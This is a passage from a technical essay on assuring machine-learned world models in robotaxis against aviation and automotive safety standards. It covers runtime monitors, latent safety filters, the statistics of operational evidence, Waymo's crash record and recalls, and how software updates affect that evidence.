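None of the evidence described so far would let the robotaxi's maker assure its world model to the highest level. When aircraft designers cannot assure a complicated component to the level the whole function needs, they can add a simple component that they can assure to that level. The simple component takes over when the complicated one reaches a set limit. The maker then has less to prove about the complicated component, as long as the simple one can handle every situation in which it must take over.

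### Simplex and ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper on the "simplex architecture" and a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who described it as using simplicity to control complexity. Nagarajan and colleagues were helping to revise the aviation standard based on this idea. The standards body ASTM published the revision as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Its "complex function" can be any part not developed to accepted aviation practice, including one based on machine learning.

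Four assured parts surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements. A safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. A recovery function supplies alternative commands, and a switch passes on either these or the complex function's commands. The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch over and recover.

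ASTM's first worked example is the ground-collision system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the unproven part is the pilot. The pilot flies until impact is imminent, then an autopilot steers the aircraft away from the ground and the system returns control to the pilot.

The designer must also work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of situations in which one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. The designer may use the system only in situations that belong to at least one R and at least one M. ASTM also advises against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function.

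### How much the monitor lowers the model's level

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the function needs Level A, the parts that guard it, including the monitor, need Level A too. The guarded model can be assigned a lower level under the rules in ARP4754B, the guideline on developing aircraft systems.

If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both go wrong, ARP4754B lets the applicant develop one part at Level A and the other no lower than Level C, or both at Level B. The parts need different requirements and separate development, so that neither a wrong requirement nor a programmer's mistake can affect both. Each part must also meet the level required for the worst harm it could cause alone. If the world model could cause even one kind of fatal crash that the monitor cannot prevent, the model stays at Level A.

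ISO 26262 has a similar procedure for cars, called ASIL decomposition. Each part must be able to meet the safety goal by itself, and engineers must analyse what could make both fail together.

| Starting level | Monitor | Monitored part, at the lowest | Other permitted splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Level A | A | C | B and B |
| Aviation, Level B | B | D | C and C |
| Road vehicle, ASIL D | D | QM (ordinary quality control) | C and A, or B and B |

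The road standard is therefore less strict. A robotaxi maker with an ASIL D monitor could develop the world model under ordinary quality control, while an aircraft maker would still have to show the authority that its model meets Level C. Level C is the highest level in the draft aviation standard for learned components, so a Level A monitor around a Level C world model would fit that standard in principle. In Europe, the applicant should first agree on this arrangement with EASA, because the agency does not lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system.

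ASIL decomposition also applies only to malfunctions. If the model loses track of a child because of gaps in its training data, there is no ASIL to divide, and the manufacturer has to show that the car and monitor together meet the target for collisions chosen under ISO 21448.

### A braking monitor for the robotaxi

Suppose the maker adds a monitor that checks whether the car can still stop before every object in its path.

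The monitor takes speed from the wheel sensors, steering angle from the steering column, and object positions from a lidar that the world model does not use. It takes nothing from the model's latent state. Conventional code groups the lidar's points and treats anything more than 20 centimetres above the road as an object, without classifying it.

Ten times a second, it works out the strip of road that the car would cover while braking, widened by half a metre on each side. It lets the planner continue only if the gap to the nearest object in that strip satisfies

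gap ≥ 0.2v + v²/8 + 1

with distances in metres and the speed v in metres a second. The first term allows a fifth of a second for the next check and for the brakes to respond. The second is the braking distance at 4 m/s², the figure for wet leaves, and the last is a margin. At 50 km/h the car needs a gap of about 28 metres, and at 30 km/h about 11. If the gap is too short, the monitor brakes as hard as the road allows along the present path. It returns control when the strip has been clear for a full second, which stops it from switching back and forth.

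This rule is too strict for ordinary traffic because it treats a moving car ahead as a stationary obstacle. If that car travels at speed u and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the monitor can subtract the car's stopping distance, u²/16, from the required gap. When both cars are doing 50 km/h, the gap falls to about 16 metres. But the monitor must now measure the other car's speed, and someone has to justify the 8 m/s² limit.

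| Situation | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| The model loses a pedestrian standing in the lane, in plain view | Stops the car in time |
| The model expects dry-road braking on wet leaves | Stops the car in time |
| A hidden child steps out six metres ahead | Brakes, but the car still hits the child at about 44 km/h |
| The model wrongly expects an oncoming driver to slow down | Nothing, until the other car enters the strip |
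| A lorry's thin steel tail-lift sticks out at bumper height, and neither the camera nor the lidar picks it up | Nothing |

The rule does not cover the hidden child. The maker could add a second rule that treats the edge of a parked van as a possible pedestrian. With the same cautious braking figure, that would hold the car to about 20 km/h wherever someone could appear six metres ahead. Handling the oncoming driver would require another rule, about right of way and closing speeds. Each added rule covers more hazards but makes the monitor harder to verify. No rule will help with the tail-lift, because the difficulty is detecting it. Using a different type of sensor makes it less likely that the monitor and the model will miss the same object, but heavy rain can blind a camera and a lidar together.

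The monitor misses two of the three model errors in the robotaxi's hazard table, so the maker could not use it to lower the model's grade for those two hazards. The maker could argue for a lower grade for the wet-leaves error, which the monitor catches.

False alarms matter too, and ASTM recommends that the designer set an acceptable rate for them. The robotaxi's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly registers spray or a plastic bag as a solid object, each car makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would make nearly 400 such stops a day. Waiting for a second detection would prevent many of them, but it would delay braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

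### Climbing away, stopping and falling over

The F-16 system works partly because an aircraft close to the ground can usually climb into empty air. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another simple recovery, from a German feasibility study of cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses a virtual fence, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

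A car can stop within a few seconds, which is safe enough on most city streets but not on a railway crossing or halfway through a left turn with traffic coming. In the turn, a late intervention could leave the robotaxi stopped in an oncoming car's lane. Hard braking also endangers whoever is behind. If the robotaxi and the car behind it are both doing 50 km/h, ten metres apart, and the second driver takes a second to react, the second car hits the robotaxi at about 25 km/h even if both brake equally hard.

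Under ASTM's definition, a recovery function that can only brake does not cover such places. The maker can keep the robotaxi away from them or add another recovery function, such as driving slowly out of the junction. Driving out requires choosing where to steer, so the maker has much more to assure than with a brake command.

Legged robots are harder still because, while an industrial arm can lock its joints, a walking robot falls when someone cuts its power, possibly onto the person it was supposed to avoid. Ma and colleagues point out that a humanoid carrying a load on a slippery floor may have to adjust its footing before it can wait. A legged robot's recovery function is therefore a balance controller that has to work from any point in a stride. If that controller is also a neural network, the robot has no simple backup.

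### Monitors inside the latent space

A distance rule is no use for hazards such as spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a monitor that works on the world model's own latent state, which they call a latent safety filter. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a small network ℓ learns to give failures a negative score. The filter then learns a value V for every latent state:

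V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if the robot has already failed, or if the model predicts that it will fail whatever it does next. When a proposed action would bring V close to zero, the filter substitutes the action with the highest predicted value.

In the main hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained one controller on a bad grip, and it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a black tablecloth. It did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The team suspects that the encoder recognised the new bags but the dynamics model could not predict how they would move. They acknowledge that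 the filter has no formal assurance, because errors can enter through the world model, the failure labels and the learned value.

If the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome, a filter like this will accept the prediction. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car driven into an area missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. They therefore train several extra predictors, and their filter treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. They tested it on a simulated task in which a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one. The new filter reduced failures more than the plain filter did, but it left the task unfinished in 8% of runs, up from 1%.

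In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained a filter against the worst outcomes that are plausible under the model. In their simulated task, a robot tilted one block to slide another onto a third, while friction, mass and bounce varied in ways hidden from the robot.

| Task | Failures with no filter | With the plain filter | With the improved filter |
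|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a bag of sweets (real robot) | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | Not tested |
| Pulling out a block (simulation) | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Sliding a block, varied physics (simulation) | 54% | 54% | 19% |

The plain filter reduced failures in the sliding task from 56% to 39% when the physics stayed fixed. Seo and Bajcsy had to limit their filter's pessimism, because the robot never completed the task when the filter also included implausible outcomes. With a real arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, they report that failures fell from 44% to 13%.

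Disagreement among predictors is an unreliable warning, because they can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and began to move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score hardly changed before the car crashed. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next observation, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. They tested four filters in 480 runs with a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. However, their filter can react only after the model has made an error.

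These reductions are useful when a failure means a dropped egg or tomato, but a monitor that leaves failure rates above 10% could not support a claim at ASIL D.

### Whether a latent filter is separate

Cao and Bansal's comparison of predicted and observed states can miss an obstacle that the encoder never records. The obstacle is then missing from both states, so they can match exactly.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested for this sort of loss in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze that contained one block, visible only in the camera images. They prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared filters that read either the planner's own latent state, a latent state trained jointly on safety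 labels, or the output of a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

| What the filter reads | Pairs it told apart | Block collisions it let through | Safe actions it refused | Goals the ball reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 0% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| A jointly trained latent state | 10% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The team had set all three filters to let through about 2% of unsafe actions overall, and all three did. The filter on the planner's latent state met that target even though it could not detect the block, because most of the hazards were walls. An assessor should therefore ask for a miss rate for each type of hazard. The 2% target was also lenient, and tightening it to 0.2% would make the filter with the separate encoder reject 28% of safe actions and the filter on the planner's latent state reject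 67%.

However, in the runs with the planner, 6% of episodes with the separate encoder ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two filters. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, which may differ from those a planner would choose.

A filter that reads the planner's latent state does not count as separate under the aviation rules. ASTM allows the monitor to use only assured data, and the latent state comes from the unproven part of the system. The input manager can check a wheel speed against a second measurement, but it cannot check the latent state this way because the numbers in it have no physical meaning. The filter also lacks the independence that ARP4754B requires, because if the encoder omits something, both the planner and the filter work from the same incomplete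 state. Wang and colleagues warn that parts that share representations and data can fail together in this way. Ma and colleagues want the world model to inform the safety mechanism but not to enforce the limits itself.

Giving the monitor a separate encoder removes one weakness it shares with the planner. If that encoder uses the same camera and training recordings as the planner, other shared weaknesses remain. The encoder is also still a neural network, and it would have to be assured at the monitor's level.

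The robotaxi's maker can still use a latent filter as part of the complex function. The filter might catch a risky manoeuvre early enough to avoid an emergency stop, but the maker should not use it to justify a lower assurance level for the model. The same applies to *AnySafe* (2025), a latent filter that lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running. ASTM expects the designer to determine such limits during design.

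### Proving the monitor's code

The braking monitor is ordinary code with written requirements, so every objective in DO-178C applies to it unchanged. It is also small enough for formal proof. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 slide deck from Collins Aerospace, recommended formal methods for the architecture around the learned part, which "may still contain surprises".

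The main obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. Engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports on a project with its partner Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the language model to get the proofs right.

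For the robotaxi, the maker could try to prove that the monitor never lets the planner continue when the measured gap is too short, that it always selects exactly one source of commands, and that no input can crash the monitor's software. An engineer would still have to confirm that the formal statements match the written requirements. The proofs would also depend on the lidar measuring accurately and the car braking at 4 m/s², so the maker would have to confirm both on a track, in the rain and on wet leaves.

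Easier proofs of code do little to help verify the world model, because there is still no formal statement of how a pedestrian will behave that anyone could prove.

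## Evidence from operation, and what a software update does to it

Nobody can specify exactly how a pedestrian will behave, but the robotaxi's maker can put cars on the road and count how often they fail. Whether that record can replace the missing verification depends on how rare failures must be and how long the software stays the same.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is

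e^(−rt)

After a clean run, an assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 hours, a machine must run for about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a failure. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, it must run for 3 billion hours, which would take one machine about 340,000 years. A single failure raises the required time from about 3/r to about 4.7/r, where r is the rate to be shown. The calculation assumes that the test conditions match future use, the software does not change, and somebody notices every failure.

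### Why aviation relies on process

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

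Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and the robotaxi plans ten times a second. Its maker could speed up the tests only by using a simulator, and the result would be no more reliable than the simulator.

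Engineers can also fit a trend to the failure rate as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for one experimental program. Their trend reached the target failure rate only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In their data from a command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

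They also calculated what a clean run should mean to someone with no prior opinion of the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. A stronger conclusion requires a strong prior belief that the software is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process justifies one. If a process has succeeded on all of n projects, similar reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next, so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

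The committee behind DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, examined methods of estimating software error rates and decided not to set numerical requirements because it could not trust the results enough. Aviation relies on process because testing cannot provide an error rate, though no one has shown that the process provides one either. Other industries have not abandoned statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it at its top level, while noting that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate.

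Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that the software does not need to be so reliable. They cite draft British nuclear guidance that ruled out claiming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. The robotaxi has a separate braking monitor for the same reason.

### Road deaths

Cars need much less evidence from operation, because human drivers set a lower standard. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing three by that rate gives a requirement of about 273 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the requirement to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the half-year,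 which lowers it to 268 million.

Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, about 330 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic condition. Carmakers can also start with a few cars and a safety driver, and a typical crash hurts few people. An aircraft maker cannot put a flight-control program whose safety is in doubt into service to measure its accident rate.

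If the robotaxi's maker had 1,000 cars, each driving 4,000 hours a year at an average of 15 miles an hour, the fleet would cover 273 million miles in about four and a half years. But even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Such a fleet would need about 1.9 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers, if the test allowed for some deaths.

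### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless fleet is the best documented. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the figure as 271 million. This is almost exactly the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is below the national average. However, Waymo's headline results do not show whether its death rate is below that average, because they group deaths with serious injuries.

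Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference far too large to be chance. For crashes with serious or worse injuries, the reduction is 95%, but it is based on far fewer crashes. An earlier Waymo update, at 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction and about one serious-injury crash prevented every eight days. Those two figures imply about three such crashes against an expected 40. Even with so few crashes, the true reduction would probably be at least 78%, ignoring any uncertainty in the benchmark.

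These figures come from the product's manufacturer, but outside evidence is broadly consistent with them. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Researchers read descriptions of Waymo's incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

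They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. According to Carrier Management (2026), it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS also criticised the patchwork of American crash reporting, which makes accurate comparisons difficult.

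Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which may explain some of the reduction in injuries. This matters less for the police-reportable crashes that IIHS counted, which also fell sharply. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the cities studied is therefore strong.

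### What the miles leave out

A large number of miles can include very little experience of a particular danger. If a situation arises once in a million miles, 270 million miles include about 270 examples. If the car handled all of them safely, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate in that situation is below about 1.1%. If the situation arises once in 100 million miles, the record contains only about three examples, which are almost no evidence of how reliably the car handles it.

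The results also depend on where the cars drove. A maker that had driven only in Phoenix would have overestimated its advantage in San Francisco. Waymo's safety hub compares the company's cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so it provides no comparable evidence about freeways.

The world model's own contribution to a crash record is the hardest thing for an assessor to isolate. Waymo's generative world model is a simulator and does not drive the car. The networks that propose trajectories work with a separate validation layer. A good crash record could result from accurate predictions, or from the validation layer and other drivers compensating for bad ones.

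The robotaxi's maker could learn more by recording every time the braking monitor intervenes and comparing each prediction with what happened next. It still could not check most of the predictions, because the logs cover only the manoeuvres the car carried out.

### A violation limit of 0.1%

Parmar, who proposed flight-software rigour for world models, includes a criterion that might seem to settle how good an operating record must be. In safety-critical uses, the "constraint violation rate" should be below 0.1%. The checklist does not define what the percentage is a share of, and the answer changes the limit enormously. For the robotaxi:

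| What 0.1% is a share of | Number per hour | Violations allowed per car |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 2.3 million | About 2,300 an hour |
| Planning cycles | 36,000 | 36 an hour |
| Trips of 20 minutes | 3 | One in about 333 hours |
| Hours of driving | 1 | One in 1,000 hours |

Counting by planning cycle is a natural choice because the car makes a decision in each cycle, but it allows up to 36 violations an hour. If every violation killed someone, that rate would be about 100 million times the rate of deaths from human driving at 30 miles an hour. Most violations would not kill anyone, but the checklist does not distinguish passing a parked car 10 centimetres too close from hitting a child. A usable limit would specify the type of violation and a rate per hour or per mile.

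Two of the other criteria are also weak. Parmar would let up to 1% of rollouts exceed a chosen uncertainty limit without human review, which for the robotaxi means 23,000 rollouts an hour. The other criterion requires the amplification ratio, which measures how much one corrupted input disturbs later predictions, to stay below 5 at the tenth step. Parmar's toy network, which had random weights, was far below 5 by the fifth step, so an untrained network would probably pass.

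### What happens to the evidence after a change

The 3/r calculation assumes that the software stays the same. When developers change approved flight software, DO-178C calls for them to do a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change could affect, and to verify those parts again.

Suppose an aircraft maker wants the spoilers to rise at a wheel speed above 60 knots instead of 70. Engineers follow the traceability links from the requirement to one comparison in the code and to the tests at 69, 70 and 71 knots. They replace those tests with ones at 59, 60 and 61 knots, check every function that uses the result of the comparison, and ask the safety engineers whether the lower threshold creates a new hazard. The evidence for unrelated functions stays valid.

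This analysis can miss things even in ordinary code, as with the 1998 revision that exposed the hidden error in the Boeing 777's software.

The robotaxi's engineers have no comparable links to follow. If they add recordings of hidden cyclists and retrain the whole model, training can change every weight and therefore any prediction. The only safe assumption for the impact analysis is that the change could affect all learned behaviour.

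| Evidence | After the maker retrains the world model |
|---|---|
| Tests of the program that runs the network | Still valid if the code, compiler and network layout stay the same |
| Verification of the braking monitor | Still valid, because the monitor does not use the model |
| Tests on held-out recordings | Repeat them all, mostly with computer time |
| Sealed test set | Uses up another attempt |
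| Proofs about the learned weights | Repeat them all |
| Track tests with dummy pedestrians | Repeat them, which could take up to 1,900 hours |
| Miles driven on public roads | Apply directly only to the old version |

The maker can keep more of its test evidence valid by retraining less of the system. If it freezes the encoder and dynamics model and retrains only the scorer, the predicted futures stay the same, so the tests of those predictions remain valid, but it still has to retest the choice of manoeuvre. Retraining only the scorer won't fix a fault in what the encoder retains, which might be the problem with a hidden cyclist.

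After an update, the miles driven are the hardest evidence to replace. At Waymo's reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week, a single unchanged version would need well over a year to cover 273 million miles. Aircraft software can stay in use that long. The algorithm behind the 2008 Qantas accident dated from the early 1990s. But NIO released three versions of its world model in 18 months. If a fleet of Waymo's size were updated that often, no version would cover 273 million miles before it was replaced.

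Discarding all the old miles after an update would be too strict, since a new version usually resembles the last. But a bad fix can reduce reliability without limit, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Suppose a maker is 99% sure that an update leaves the failure rate unchanged. If there is a 1% chance that the rate becomes ten times as high, the expected rate rises by 9%. If it could instead become 1,000 times as high, the expected rate is about 11 times the old one. To keep counting the old miles, the maker therefore needs evidence about both how likely the update is to be bad and how bad it could be. Littlewood and Strigini also cite large programs in which another fix eventually became as likely to make things worse as better.

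### Recalls and the freeway ban

In a recall of driving software, the maker usually reports a safety defect to NHTSA and sends the cars an update. Because every car in a fleet may run the same software, one defect can affect all of them.

In June 2026, six months after its school-bus recall, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software did not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix.

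The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited repeated incursions despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It is unclear whether the three cars had the remedy from the June recall. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

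Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Later that week it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a register based on press reports, cites one that put the total at 3,871 vehicles. Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update for the junctions but was still developing the remedy for closed lanes.

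Waymo said the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the defect. A fleet can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers even when every car has a fault that could kill a road worker.

### Regression tests, staged releases and incident reports

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Comparing a world model's overall scores before and after the update can miss such failures. Suppose the old model loses track of a pedestrian in 1,000 of 100,000 recordings and the new one in 800. The new model might have fixed 500 of the old failures and introduced 300 new ones. Engineers should examine those 300 individually before release, especially if they have something in common, such as a white van in the scene.

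The maker should also run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and list every cycle in which the chosen manoeuvre changes. If the choice changes in 0.5% of cycles, the maker can concentrate its track tests on those scenes. The comparison does not cover situations that arise only because the new version drives differently, so it still needs closed-loop simulation and road tests.

In a staged release, the maker updates a few cars first. This limits the harm from a bad update, but crash counts are a slow way to detect that harm. At Waymo's mileage and injury-crash rate, a maker that updated its whole fleet would need about four weeks of data to have a five in six chance of detecting a doubling in injury crashes, accepting a 3% chance of a false alarm. If it updated only 5% of the cars, it would need about 80 weeks.

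Events that happen more often give faster warnings. Suppose the monitor normally intervenes once in 100 hours of driving. Fifty of the maker's 1,000 cars would record about 38 interventions a week, so a rise to 77 a week would be obvious within days. But the monitor cannot warn about hidden pedestrians, so the maker also needs the roadside cameras and track tests for that hazard.

Incident reports from one software version can be used to test the next. The maker should reconstruct each serious incident as a test, add variations in light, vehicle colour and road layout, and run them all on every later version. It should report near misses and closed-lane incursions as well as collisions, because the freeway defect caused no collisions. Each report should also record the exact software version, or nobody can tell whether an update failed or had not yet reached the car.

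The maker should keep the previous version ready to reinstall, with its evidence intact. Airlines reinstalled the earlier software on many of the affected A320s in November 2025. Going back works only if the update introduced the fault. If every earlier version also drives into closed lanes, the maker has to keep the cars off roads with lane closures until it has tested a remedy.
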